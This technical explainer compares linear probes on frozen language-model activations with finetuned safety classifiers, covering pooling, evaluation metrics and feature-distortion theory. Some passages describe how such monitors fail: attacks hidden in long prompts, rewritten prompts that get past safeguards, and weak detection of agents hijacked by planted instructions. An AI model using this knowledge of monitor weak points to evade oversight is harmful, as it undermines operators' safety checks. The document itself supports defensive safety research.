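# When Probes on Frozen Representations Outperform Finetuning for Safety Classification

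## What is a frozen-feature probe, and what is it compared with?

A safety classifier is a program that reads text going into or coming out of a language model and scores it for a particular safety concern. A harm detector checks for harmful content, such as a prompt asking for help with a cyberattack. A refusal detector checks whether the model is refusing a request, or whether it should. Companies that run chatbots use these scores to block requests or to pass doubtful ones to a more expensive checker, an arrangement called a cascade.

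Developers usually build safety classifiers on a pretrained language model, called the backbone, because its internal features already separate many kinds of text. They can freeze the backbone and train a small linear classifier, called a linear probe, on those features, or they can finetune the backbone by continuing to train its weights on the safety labels. Finetuning usually scores higher on test data that resemble the training data, but a probe sometimes scores higher when labels are scarce or the test data come from a different source.

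### From a prompt to a probability

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses a typical training set of 4,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign. The backbone splits each prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. These vectors are called activations, features, representations or hidden states. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers and $d = 8192$, so a 100-token prompt produces 8,000 vectors.

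A probe needs only one vector per prompt. The builder picks a layer, pools that layer's activations over the tokens into a single vector $h$, and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful, and training adjusts only the vector $w$ and the number $b$. This is ordinary logistic regression, which finds the $w$ and $b$ that give the 4,000 labels the highest probability, with a penalty that keeps $w$ small. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction the prompt lies. The probe can therefore succeed only if a flat boundary can separate most harmful prompts from most benign ones in the frozen backbone's activations.

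The choice of layer matters somewhat, and the best one is usually in the middle of the network. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation (training on part of the data and scoring on the rest) to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

For that model, the probe has $d + 1 = 8193$ parameters. Full finetuning would change all 70 billion of the model's parameters, over eight million times as many. The probe also adds almost no computation if the backbone is the model already answering the user, because that model computes the activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe uses about six orders of magnitude less compute than a separate language-model monitor.

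### Pooling over tokens

With $h_t$ for the activation at token $t$ and $T$ tokens in the prompt, the simplest ways to pool are these:

- Mean: $h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$.
- Last token: $h = h_T$. In most language models the last token is the only one whose activation can depend on the whole prompt.
- Maximum: score every token with $w \cdot h_t + b$ and keep the highest score.

How a probe combines information across tokens can decide whether it works at all. Averaging gives 50 harmful tokens in a 10,000-token prompt only 0.5% of the weight. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for cyberattack requests at Google DeepMind. Their mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts. A probe that took the maximum of a running average over tokens missed under 2% of the same attacks, but its false alarm rate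 on long benign prompts rose from 0.5% to nearly 14%. This happened because a long prompt contains many stretches of text, and a single suspicious-looking one can trigger the probe.

Last-token pooling did consistently badly for McKenzie and colleagues, whose task was to spot conversations with serious real-world stakes. It did better in work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* describes how they first appended a question asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, so that the last token came just before the backbone's answer. Some probes also learn a second vector that sets each token's weight ("attention" pooling), which roughly doubles the probe's parameter count while the backbone stays frozen.

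### What finetuning changes

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write both methods as one formula. Let $g_\theta(x)$ be the features that a backbone with weights $\theta$ computes for input $x$, and let $v$ be the head, the final layer that turns features into a prediction:

$$f(x) = v \cdot g_\theta(x).$$

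Linear probing holds $\theta$ at its pretrained value and trains only the head $v$. Full finetuning starts from the same $\theta$ and trains $v$ and $\theta$ together. Finetuning can reach every classifier that a probe can, plus many others, so it fits the training labels better. Kumar and colleagues argue that it also distorts the features, because training changes them along directions present in the training data and leaves them unchanged along other directions. Their remedy, LP-FT, trains the head first and then all the weights.

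Partial finetuning lies between the two. One version retrains only the last few layers. Cunningham and colleagues retrained the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of a large Claude model and found no clear gain from going past one. Another version is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for models too large to retrain whole. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small correction beside it,

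$$W' = W + s\,BA,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension $r$, the rank. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and $r = 16$, the correction has 32,768 trainable numbers where $W$ has about a million. Descriptions of LoRA often say that it "freezes" the pretrained weights, which is true and easy to misread. The correction changes what every adapted layer computes, so the features move. LoRA is a form of finetuning, and a LoRA classifier is no evidence about frozen features.

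Finetuned classifiers also differ in their heads. Some replace the model's output layer with a randomly initialized classification head. Others keep the pretrained output layer, which normally predicts the next token, and are trained to answer a question about the prompt with a word such as "harmful" or "not". Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared the two on prompt safety with a 400-million-parameter model. Switching heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point under both LoRA and full finetuning, which was within the experiment's noise. So differences in heads probably matter little when reading comparisons of probes with finetuned models, at least at that size.

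### Three comparisons that share a headline

The sentence "a probe beat a finetuned model" can describe three quite different experiments.

- Comparison A: the probe and the finetuned classifier have the same backbone and the same labels.
- Comparison B: the labels are the same, but the probe reads a larger backbone than the one that was finetuned.
- Comparison C: the opponent is a ready-made guard model, a separate language model that somebody else finetuned to label text safe or unsafe, using other labels.

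Only A isolates the effect of freezing. The probe may do better in B because a bigger network has better features, and in C because the probe's training labels suit the test.

The choice can flip the result. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, ran both A and C on records of language-model agents using tools, some of them unsafe. Their measure was macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the safe and unsafe classes. In comparison C, a plain linear probe on Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B beat released guards from the same model families by 18 to 42 points. Then they fully finetuned those two backbones on the probe's own training data. In this comparison A the probe lost, by 3.5 points on Qwen and 4.2 on Llama. (More elaborate readouts of the same frozen features made up most or all of the difference.)

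Most of the probe's apparent advantage over the guards, then, did not come from freezing. The probe was trained on examples from the same six benchmarks it was tested on, while the guards were built for other data and other definitions of "unsafe". Thresholds explain another part of the gap. When Jiao and Anderson reset each guard's threshold separately for each benchmark, Qwen3Guard-4B's score rose from 38.4 to 54.4, still far below the probe's 80.7.

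Guards also differ greatly from one another. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason at length, two guards built on the same Qwen3-8B backbone were trained on 1.19 million and 2.80 million examples, and the one with more data scored higher. The same frozen-feature probe could plausibly beat one and lose to the other. This caution also applies to *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes probe-based guards for 29 open models as competitive with the best standalone guards. That is a type C result, useful for choosing a product.

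Type B results are common because they address the practical question of whether to probe a large model that is already running or add a second, smaller classifier. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama and finetuned models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on the same synthetic labels. The probes did about as well as the medium-sized finetuned models. Cunningham and colleagues found that their better probes on a large Claude model performed at a level between finetuned models that take about 2% and 9% as much compute to run as the large one. They also finetuned the large model itself, which gives a type A comparison, and it beat the probes.

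Even comparison A can mislead if one side gets more careful tuning. Alderete and colleagues at first found full finetuning 2.1 points ahead of LoRA on one of their models, but the lead vanished when they chose both learning rates (the size of each training step) by the same search. Finetuning has many more settings to get wrong than a probe does, so any surprising win by a probe may be due to poor tuning of the finetuned model.

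### Test data and error rates

In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from a different one. Classifiers can do much worse on OOD data. The best finetuned model of Alderete and colleagues averaged 84.6% accuracy over the safe and unsafe classes on held-out ID prompts, and 69.6% on an OOD collection that included prompts rewritten to get past safeguards. The score of Jiao and Anderson's probe on Qwen also fell, from 80.7 to 62.6, when they left each benchmark out of training before testing on it.

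The usual summary of a classifier's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing a threshold, but a deployed detector needs one. The threshold determines the false positive rate, which is the share of benign cases wrongly flagged, and the true positive rate, which is the share of harmful cases caught.

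A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose a test has 1,000 benign and 100 harmful prompts, and an operator tolerates a 1% false positive rate, which allows ten false alarms.

| Detector | How it ranks the prompts | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 benign prompts on top, then all 100 harmful, then the other 980 benign | 0.98 | 0 of 100 |
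| Second | 90 harmful prompts on top, then all 1,000 benign, then the last 10 harmful | 0.90 | 90 of 100 |

The first detector reaches its limit of ten false alarms before it flags a single harmful prompt. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a similar real case. A probe for detecting agents that obey malicious instructions planted in their data had an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms. That is a small sample, but in another of Gao's tests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64% at the same nominal setting.

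This is because false positive rates below 1% make up one hundredth of the curve's horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use log-space AUROC, which puts false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as that from 1% to 10%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measure and range. The alternative, reporting the true positive rate at one chosen false positive rate, is easier to interpret but noisier. In the table above, the true positive rate depends on the scores of about ten benign prompts.

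Low false positive rates matter because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million daily prompts are harmful, a 1% false positive rate produces about 10,000 false alarms, so about 99 of every 100 alarms are false even if the detector catches every attack. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that at a much higher attack rate of 2%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alerts for each true one. False positive limits in real systems are well under 1%. The Anthropic system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flags 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

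The choice of measure can also change which method performs better. On AUROC, the probes of McKenzie and colleagues beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama prompted to judge the stakes, but at a 1% false positive rate the prompted Llama did better. At that rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%, although the probes' average AUROC was above 0.91.

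## Why can finetuning harm accuracy on unfamiliar data?

Finetuning can reach every classifier that a probe can, so if it does worse on OOD data, the reason must be the path that training takes. Many settings of the weights fit the training labels equally well, and the path determines which one training reaches. Kumar and colleagues analysed that path in a model simple enough for proofs. In their explanation, called feature distortion, finetuning changes some features and leaves others alone, and the head ends up fitting the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

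### A backbone reduced to one matrix

Let the input $x$ be a vector of $d$ numbers, and replace the backbone by a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows. Each row computes one feature, so $Bx$ is a vector of $k$ features, and the head $v$ combines them:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x = w^\top x, \qquad w = B^\top v.$$

The whole model is a linear function with coefficients $w$. But training adjusts $v$ and $B$ separately, as in a deep network, and this affects which $w$ training arrives at.

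The true labels are $y = w_\star^\top x$ with $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$. Here $B_\star$ holds the ideal features, which work for ID and OOD inputs alike, and $v_\star$ is the ideal head. Pretraining has supplied a matrix $B_0$ close to $B_\star$. In both matrices the rows have length one and stand at right angles to each other. The loss on $n$ training examples is the squared error,

$$L(v,B) = \sum_{i=1}^n e_i^2, \qquad e_i = v^\top B x_i - y_i.$$

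The training inputs span only a subspace $S$ of the input space, with dimension $m < d-k$. Kumar and colleagues give $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 100$ and $m = 5{,}000$ as example values, in which case the training inputs have no component in half of the directions. OOD inputs do have components in those directions. For a harm detector, one of them might distinguish a style of attack that no training prompt used.

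Both methods train by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The probe keeps $B$ fixed at $B_0$, while finetuning starts from $B_0$ and a head $v_0$ that is zero or random.

### What moves and what stays

The derivative of the error $e_i$ with respect to $B$ is the matrix $v x_i^\top$, so the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i e_i\, v\, x_i^\top.$$

Now take a direction $u$ at right angles to every training input, so that $x_i^\top u = 0$ for all $i$. Then

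$$(\nabla_B L)\,u = 2\sum_i e_i\, v\,(x_i^\top u) = 0.$$

The features $Bu$ therefore never move, however long finetuning runs. Features of inputs inside $S$ do move for as long as errors remain.

This would be harmless if the head ended up at the right value, since the output along $u$ is $v^\top B_0 u$ and $B_0$ is good. A second fact prevents that. Write $g = \sum_i e_i x_i$. Under gradient flow the head and the features change at the rates

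$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2Bg, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -2v g^\top.$$

The product rule then gives the same rate of change for $vv^\top$ and for $BB^\top$, namely $-2(Bg v^\top + v g^\top B^\top)$. So their difference stays constant:

$$vv^\top - BB^\top = v_0v_0^\top - B_0B_0^\top \quad \text{at all times.}$$

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proved this for any two consecutive linear layers and any differentiable loss. Summing the diagonal entries shows that $\|v\|^2 - \|B\|^2$ is also constant, so the head can grow only if the feature matrix grows too.

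A head that starts at zero has to grow to fit the labels. As $B$ grows, only the features of familiar inputs get larger. With these larger features, a small head is enough to fit the training labels, but it is too small for the features of unfamiliar inputs, which have not grown.

### A worked example

In an example with two input dimensions and one feature, $B = (b_1, b_2)$ and $v$ is a single number. The true weight vector is $w_\star = (1.2,\ 1.6)$. All training inputs lie along the first axis, so the labels determine the first weight, 1.2, but carry no information about the second, 1.6. The pretrained feature, $B_0 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, points in the same direction as $w_\star$.

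Fitting the probe requires $0.6v = 1.2$, so it learns $v = 2$. Its coefficients are $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2,\ 1.6)$, which are correct on both axes, including the one missing from the training data.

Finetuning starts from $v = 0$. The second entry of $B$ stays at 0.8, and the invariant becomes

$$b_1^2 - v^2 = 0.6^2 - 0^2 = 0.36.$$

Training stops when $v b_1 = 1.2$. Substituting one equation into the other gives $v^2(v^2 + 0.36) = 1.44$, so $v \approx 1.02$ and $b_1 \approx 1.18$. The final coefficients are $(1.20,\ 0.81)$. Finetuning fits the training data as well as the probe does, but its second coefficient is about half its correct value. The first coefficient reached 1.2 partly because $b_1$ nearly doubled, which did not increase the second coefficient.

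The pretrained feature was perfect here. The next table repeats the calculation with features that point in slightly wrong directions. The angle is between the pretrained feature and the training axis, and the correct second coefficient is always 1.6.

| Pretrained feature | Angle | Probe: second coefficient (error) | Finetuning: second coefficient (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 53° | 1.60 (0) | 0.81 (0.79) |
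| (0.8, 0.6) | 37° | 0.90 (0.70) | 0.58 (1.02) |
| (0.352, 0.936) | 69° | 3.19 (1.59) | 1.00 (0.60) |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 74° | 4.11 (2.51) | 1.03 (0.57) |

The features at 37° and 69° are both about 16° from the true angle, in opposite directions. The probe beats finetuning with one and does much worse than finetuning with the other, so the size of the feature error alone does not determine which method is more accurate.

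This is because the probe's second coefficient is $1.2 \times b_2/b_1$, or $1.2\tan\theta$ for a feature at angle $\theta$. Its slope is $1.2/\cos^2\theta$, so it rises more and more steeply as $\theta$ approaches 90°. A feature at 74° responds only weakly to the training inputs, so the probe multiplies it by more than four to fit them, which increases the error on the second axis by the same factor.

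Finetuning also ends at $1.2 \times b_2/b_1$, but $b_1$ has grown, so its second coefficient is always below the probe's. When the feature leans towards the training data, the probe's coefficient is already too low, and finetuning's is even lower. When the feature leans away, the probe's coefficient is too high, and the distortion from finetuning lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. This happens by luck, but it isn't rare. In this example, finetuning is more accurate than the probe for every feature at more than about 62°.

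### The general bound on finetuning

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues extends the perfect-feature case to any number of features. At every time $t$ during finetuning,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left( c\,\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error on OOD inputs. The published statement omits the constant $c$, but the formula needs it because the proof drops constant factors. The other terms work as follows.

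- $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how badly the starting head is misaligned with the ideal one. A zero head gives $\varphi = \|v_\star\|^2$. A random head is also badly misaligned with high probability, whatever its scale.
- $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)$ depends on the angle between the features and the training data. $R_0$ is the space that the rows of $B_0$ span, and $S^\perp$ contains the directions at right angles to the data. The cosine is the smallest length that a unit vector in $R_0$ can have after projection onto $S^\perp$. If it is zero, some combination of features responds only to familiar directions, and the bound gives nothing.
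- $\epsilon$ is the feature error, an upper bound on the distance between $B_0$ and $B_\star$ after the best possible rotation.
- $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over OOD inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is its smallest singular value. It is large only if OOD inputs vary in every direction.

The worked example with the perfect feature has $\varphi = 4$, $\|w_\star\| = 2$, a cosine of 0.8 and $\epsilon = 0$. With $c = 1$ and $\Sigma$ the identity matrix, the bound is $0.8 \times 4/9 \approx 0.36$. The true error is 0.79.

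The bound subtracts $\epsilon$, even though worse features should raise the error, because feature error and distortion can cancel, as they do in the last two rows of the table. Kumar and colleagues consider such cancellation very unlikely in general but could not rule it out. As a result, the bound quickly becomes uninformative as $\epsilon$ grows. For the feature $(0.8, 0.6)$, the first term is 0.27 and $\epsilon$ is 0.28, so the bound is negative although finetuning's actual error is 1.02. With 100 features, $\|w_\star\| = 1$ and a zero head, the first term is at most $0.025c$, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is smaller than that.

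The head term also does not detect a head with the wrong sign. It contains only squares, so it has the same value at $v_0 = -v_\star$ as at perfect alignment. If the worked example starts at $v = -2$, the invariant keeps the head negative, so finetuning flips the sign of $b_1$ instead. Finetuning ends at $(1.2,\ -1.6)$ with an error of 3.2, while the bound is zero.

The proof runs by contradiction. Suppose that at some moment finetuning had a small OOD error.

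1. Outside the training directions the features are still those of $B_0$, which are nearly ideal. Small error there forces the head $v$ to be close to $v_\star$.
2. If $v$ is close to $v_\star$ and the overall coefficients $B^\top v$ are close to $w_\star$, then $B^\top v_\star$ is close to $w_\star$ too. So is $B_0^\top v_\star$, because $B_0$ is nearly ideal.
3. Multiply the invariant by $v_\star$ on both sides, which gives $(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - \|B_0^\top v_\star\|^2 = (v^\top v_\star)^2 - \|B^\top v_\star\|^2$. By step 2 the two terms with $B$ nearly cancel, so $(v_0^\top v_\star)^2$ must be close to $(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2$.

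That contradicts the assumption that the starting head is badly misaligned. The argument also explains why LP-FT should help, since it starts from the head that a probe has learned. In the worked example, the gradient is zero at $v = 2$, so finetuning from there changes nothing.

### Why stopping early does not help

Stopping finetuning early cannot bring its OOD error below the bound, because the proof relies only on the frozen features and the invariant, and both hold throughout training. This error therefore isn't due to overfitting, which early stopping could prevent.

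In the worked example, the head rises steadily from 0 to 1.02, so the second coefficient rises from 0 to 0.81. Stopping earlier would leave the second coefficient even further from 1.6, and the first coefficient would also be wrong.

### When the probe wins, and what it gives up

A lower bound on finetuning's error does not show that the probe does better. For that, Kumar and colleagues need an upper bound on the probe's OOD error. Up to a constant that depends on the training distribution and the failure probability, it is

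$$\frac{\epsilon\,\|w_\star\|}{\cos^2\theta_{\max}(R_0, S)}.$$

This cosine compares the features with the training directions themselves. It generalizes the $1/\cos^2\theta$ in the worked example, where a feature nearly perpendicular to the data made the probe fail.

Theorem 3.5 combines the two bounds. It assumes that training inputs have a density on the $m$-dimensional subspace $S$, with $k < m < d-k$ and at least $m$ examples. It also assumes that neither cosine is exactly zero for the ideal features, which holds with probability one if $S$ is a random subspace. Then, for every time $t$,

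$$\frac{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{probe})}{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{finetuning at time } t)} \to 0 \quad \text{in probability, as } B_0 \to B_\star.$$

As the features improve, the probe's error shrinks to nothing while finetuning's stays above a positive floor. The theorem describes a limit and does not specify how good is good enough. For Gaussian training inputs, Kumar and colleagues do derive a threshold. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the probe wins if the feature error is below a constant times

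$$\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_\star, S^\perp)\,\cos^2\theta_{\max}(R_\star, S)\,\delta^2}{\sqrt{k}\,\log(n/\delta)},$$

where $R_\star$ is the space that the rows of $B_\star$ span. More features make the requirement stricter, and so does a poor overlap between the ideal features and either the familiar or the unfamiliar directions. Nobody can check the condition for a language model, since it involves an unspecified constant and a matrix of ideal features that nobody has.

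The ranking reverses on ID data. Proposition 3.6 covers imperfect features, where no head on $B_0$ reproduces $w_\star$. Under a similar condition on angles, and provided that finetuning converges to a local minimum, finetuning has a lower ID error than the probe with probability one. Every local minimum of a two-layer linear network under this loss is global, so finetuning reaches zero error on the training examples, which span $S$. The probe has only $k$ adjustable parameters for $m > k$ directions, so it generally cannot fit them all.

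The worked example doesn't show this drawback because it has only one feature and one training direction. Suppose the training inputs covered both axes equally and the feature were $(0.8, 0.6)$. The probe could only rescale that feature, and its best fit would be $(1.54,\ 1.15)$. Finetuning could also rotate the feature and reach $(1.2,\ 1.6)$. Finetuning's flexibility therefore helps in directions the training data cover, even though it does harm in directions they don't. A training set too small to span its own distribution also leaves some ID directions uncovered, and the probe can regain its advantage there.

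### How much of this carries over to real classifiers

A language model is not linear, and the claim that some features never move is the first thing to go. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, replaced the linear backbone with an approximation that allows any architecture, provided that the weights change only a little. They also used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. In their analysis, finetuning changes the features $\phi(x)$ of an input by

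$$\phi^{\text{FT}}(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta\sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ is the starting head and $\delta_i$ is the gap between the label and the predicted probabilities. The matrix $\Theta(x, x_i)$ measures how much a weight update that moves the features of $x_i$ also moves those of $x$. In a linear backbone it is proportional to $x^\top x_i$, which is zero for orthogonal inputs, so the frozen features of Kumar and colleagues are a special case. In a transformer, all prompts pass through the same weights, so $\Theta$ is rarely exactly zero. A more realistic claim is probably that features move less for prompts that have less in common with the training set.

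The same formula shows that the size of the starting head matters as well as its accuracy. Feature changes grow in proportion to $V_0$, while the part of the output change that comes from moving features grows with its square, so a large head can alter the outputs a lot with little distortion of the features. Tomihari and Sato also show that LoRA approximates full finetuning in a linear model, so we have no reason to expect low-rank updates to avoid the problem.

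In classification, only the sign of the output counts, but a halved coefficient can still change the predicted class when the two axes contribute to the score with opposite signs. For the input $(-1, 1)$ in the worked example, the true score is $-1.2 + 1.6 = 0.4$, which is positive. The finetuned model's score is $-1.2 + 0.81 = -0.39$, so it assigns the wrong class.

Logistic loss makes this worse. The frozen directions and the invariant still hold, as they do for any differentiable loss. But when a linear boundary can separate the training data, logistic loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so $b_1$ and $v$ increase without limit. The ratio of the second coefficient to the first, $0.8/b_1$, therefore falls towards zero. A model finetuned for long enough would almost ignore the second axis, while the probe's ratio stays at the correct 1.33.

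This weakens the result on early stopping. The theorem concerns squared error, but developers of safety classifiers mostly care about ranking, which AUROC measures. Just after finetuning starts in the worked example, the head is tiny but $b_1$ is still close to 0.6, so the coefficients are far too small but in almost exactly the right proportion. The ranking is nearly perfect at that point and gets worse as finetuning continues. The example favors early stopping, because a head with a single feature can't point in the wrong direction. Still, it shows that the theorem that no stopping time helps does not automatically extend to AUROC.

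Gradient flow is an idealisation too. Du and colleagues note that the quantity $vv^\top - BB^\top$ can drift when training takes steps of finite size. They prove that it stays small in a related problem, matrix factorisation, if the step size shrinks fast enough. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, they prove only that the squared size of each unit's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights is conserved, which is a weaker invariant. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks all weights, breaks both halves of the argument. It shrinks features even in directions without data, and it erodes the invariant. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) derives such conservation laws for the building blocks of modern networks and reports that, with weight decay, the quantities that training would otherwise conserve vanish at the optimum. A short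 finetuning run with light decay may stay close to the ideal case, but the theory does not quantify how close.

Even for linear networks, Kumar and colleagues prove only that finetuning makes errors in some directions outside the training data. They conjecture that it does so in every such direction, which would follow if the smallest angle could replace the largest in their bound, but their proof needs the largest. An OOD test set that varies along only a few new directions could therefore miss the ones where finetuning makes errors. If the OOD data hardly leave the training subspace, the theory has little bearing, and finetuning should do better because of its better fit.

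The argument also assumes that the pretrained features are good and suit both familiar and unfamiliar data. Whether language models have such features for harm has to be tested. Finding them would not by itself favor a probe, because good features also help finetuning. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, measured how accurately a linear probe could read facts, such as which continent a city is on, from eleven language models. They then finetuned all the models' weights on new facts with the same structure. Across 70 kinds of fact, the probe's accuracy before finetuning correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with the finetuned model's accuracy on new cases.

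More recent theory explains how finetuning can benefit from its starting point. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights. In these networks, finetuning can favour coordinates that were useful in pretraining and select the few that the new task needs. Whether it does depends on the scale of the initial weights. If the new head starts out too large, it outweighs what was learned in pretraining, and finetuning treats all coordinates alike. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) likewise finds that finetuning inherits a bias towards the pretrained coordinates and their signs. Both results concern learning a new task from limited data, not a shift in the test inputs,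 so they do not contradict feature distortion, but they make it hard to treat distortion as a complete account of finetuning.

If pretraining missed a feature that the task needs, a probe cannot make up for it. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) built such a case in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Their network already had 20 of the 21 relevant features, and they trained on 4,000 random inputs of 500 dimensions. The probe's test error could not fall below a certain level. Full finetuning fitted the training data almost perfectly, but it damaged the 20 original features and its test error rose. Since 4,000 random inputs span all 500 dimensions, this damage cannot come from directions missing in the data, so a nonlinear network can evidently distort its features in other ways. Training the head first only delayed the damage. Giving the head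 a much higher learning rate than the features throughout training left the old features almost intact and still learned the new one.

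## Do real networks behave this way, and does training the head first help?

The linear theory predicts that finetuning does worse than a probe on OOD data if the pretrained features are good and the test data are far from the training data. Kumar and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in 2022, and most later claims that probes generalize better come from their results. The tests on language models are fewer and smaller, and their results are less favorable to probes.

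### Ten image shifts

Each test trains a classifier on one collection of images and applies it to a different collection with the same classes. In DomainNet, the training images are sketches, and the OOD images are photographs, paintings and clip art. In Living-17, the training images for "bear" show black bears and sloth bears, and the OOD images show brown bears and polar bears. FMoW, a satellite dataset, has training images from North America and OOD images from Africa and Europe. The six training sets have ten OOD sets between them, with four for ImageNet, two for CIFAR-10 and one for each of the others.

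These are type A comparisons, with the same backbone and the same labels on both sides. The backbones came from MoCo, a method that learns from unlabelled images, or from CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. Finetuning got a search over six learning rates, and the probe got a search over the strength of its penalty on large weights. Accuracy on held-out ID data decided both searches and also when to stop finetuning. Most runs used three random seeds. (On ImageNet, which is much larger, the search covered three learning rates with one run each.)

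| Method | Average ID accuracy, 6 sets | Average OOD accuracy, 10 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The probe beat finetuning on eight of the ten OOD sets, but most of its average lead of seven points comes from DomainNet, where it led by 24 points, and two of the ImageNet variants, where it led by 18 points each. All three used CLIP backbones. This fits the theory, since CLIP's pretraining data included both photographs and sketch-like images, so its features probably suit both. The probe's other five wins were by 2.5 to 6 points.

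Finetuning won on CIFAR-10.1 (92.3% to 82.7%) and ImageNetV2 (71.5% to 69.7%). Both datasets were designed to replicate the original training data closely, so there was little shift to give the probe an advantage. Finetuning also won when the features were worse. On Living-17, the probe led OOD by 82.2% to 77.8% with a MoCo-v2 backbone. When Kumar and colleagues switched to a MoCo-v1 backbone that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, finetuning led by 71% to 66% on the same shift.

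The training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to over a million, so a shortage of labels can't explain the OOD results. It may explain the result on DomainNet, which was among the smallest sets and the only one where the probe also beat finetuning on ID data (89.4 to 84.5).

### Is distortion the reason?

The theorem on OOD error implies that no choice of stopping time lets finetuning match the probe, but it concerns squared error in a linear model. Kumar and colleagues checked whether the same is true of classification accuracy in deep networks. They chose finetuning's learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the OOD data itself, an advantage that no real developer has. This raised finetuning's average accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.3%, while the probe, with its penalty chosen the same way, reached 67.1%. The ranking changed on one dataset, the satellite images, where finetuning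 scored 40.2% and the probe 37.1%.

They also measured how far finetuning moved each image's features. In the linear model, features in directions missing from the training data don't move at all, but in the real network they moved almost as far as the others. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. OOD features moved less than ID features on four of the five datasets measured, and more on the fifth, the satellite images.

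The measured difference in distance has the sign the theory predicts, but at 11% it is weak evidence that distortion caused the drop in accuracy. Distance also doesn't capture direction, so ID and OOD features could move equally far in different directions and one head would no longer fit both.

### Training the head first

LP-FT has two stages:

1. Freeze the backbone, compute the features of every training example, and fit the head by logistic regression. The result is an ordinary linear probe.
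2. Put that head on the network, unfreeze the backbone, and train all the weights together, usually with a small learning rate.

The first stage takes little compute, so LP-FT needs about as much compute as finetuning. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues made the compute exactly equal by giving each stage half the usual number of passes through the data.

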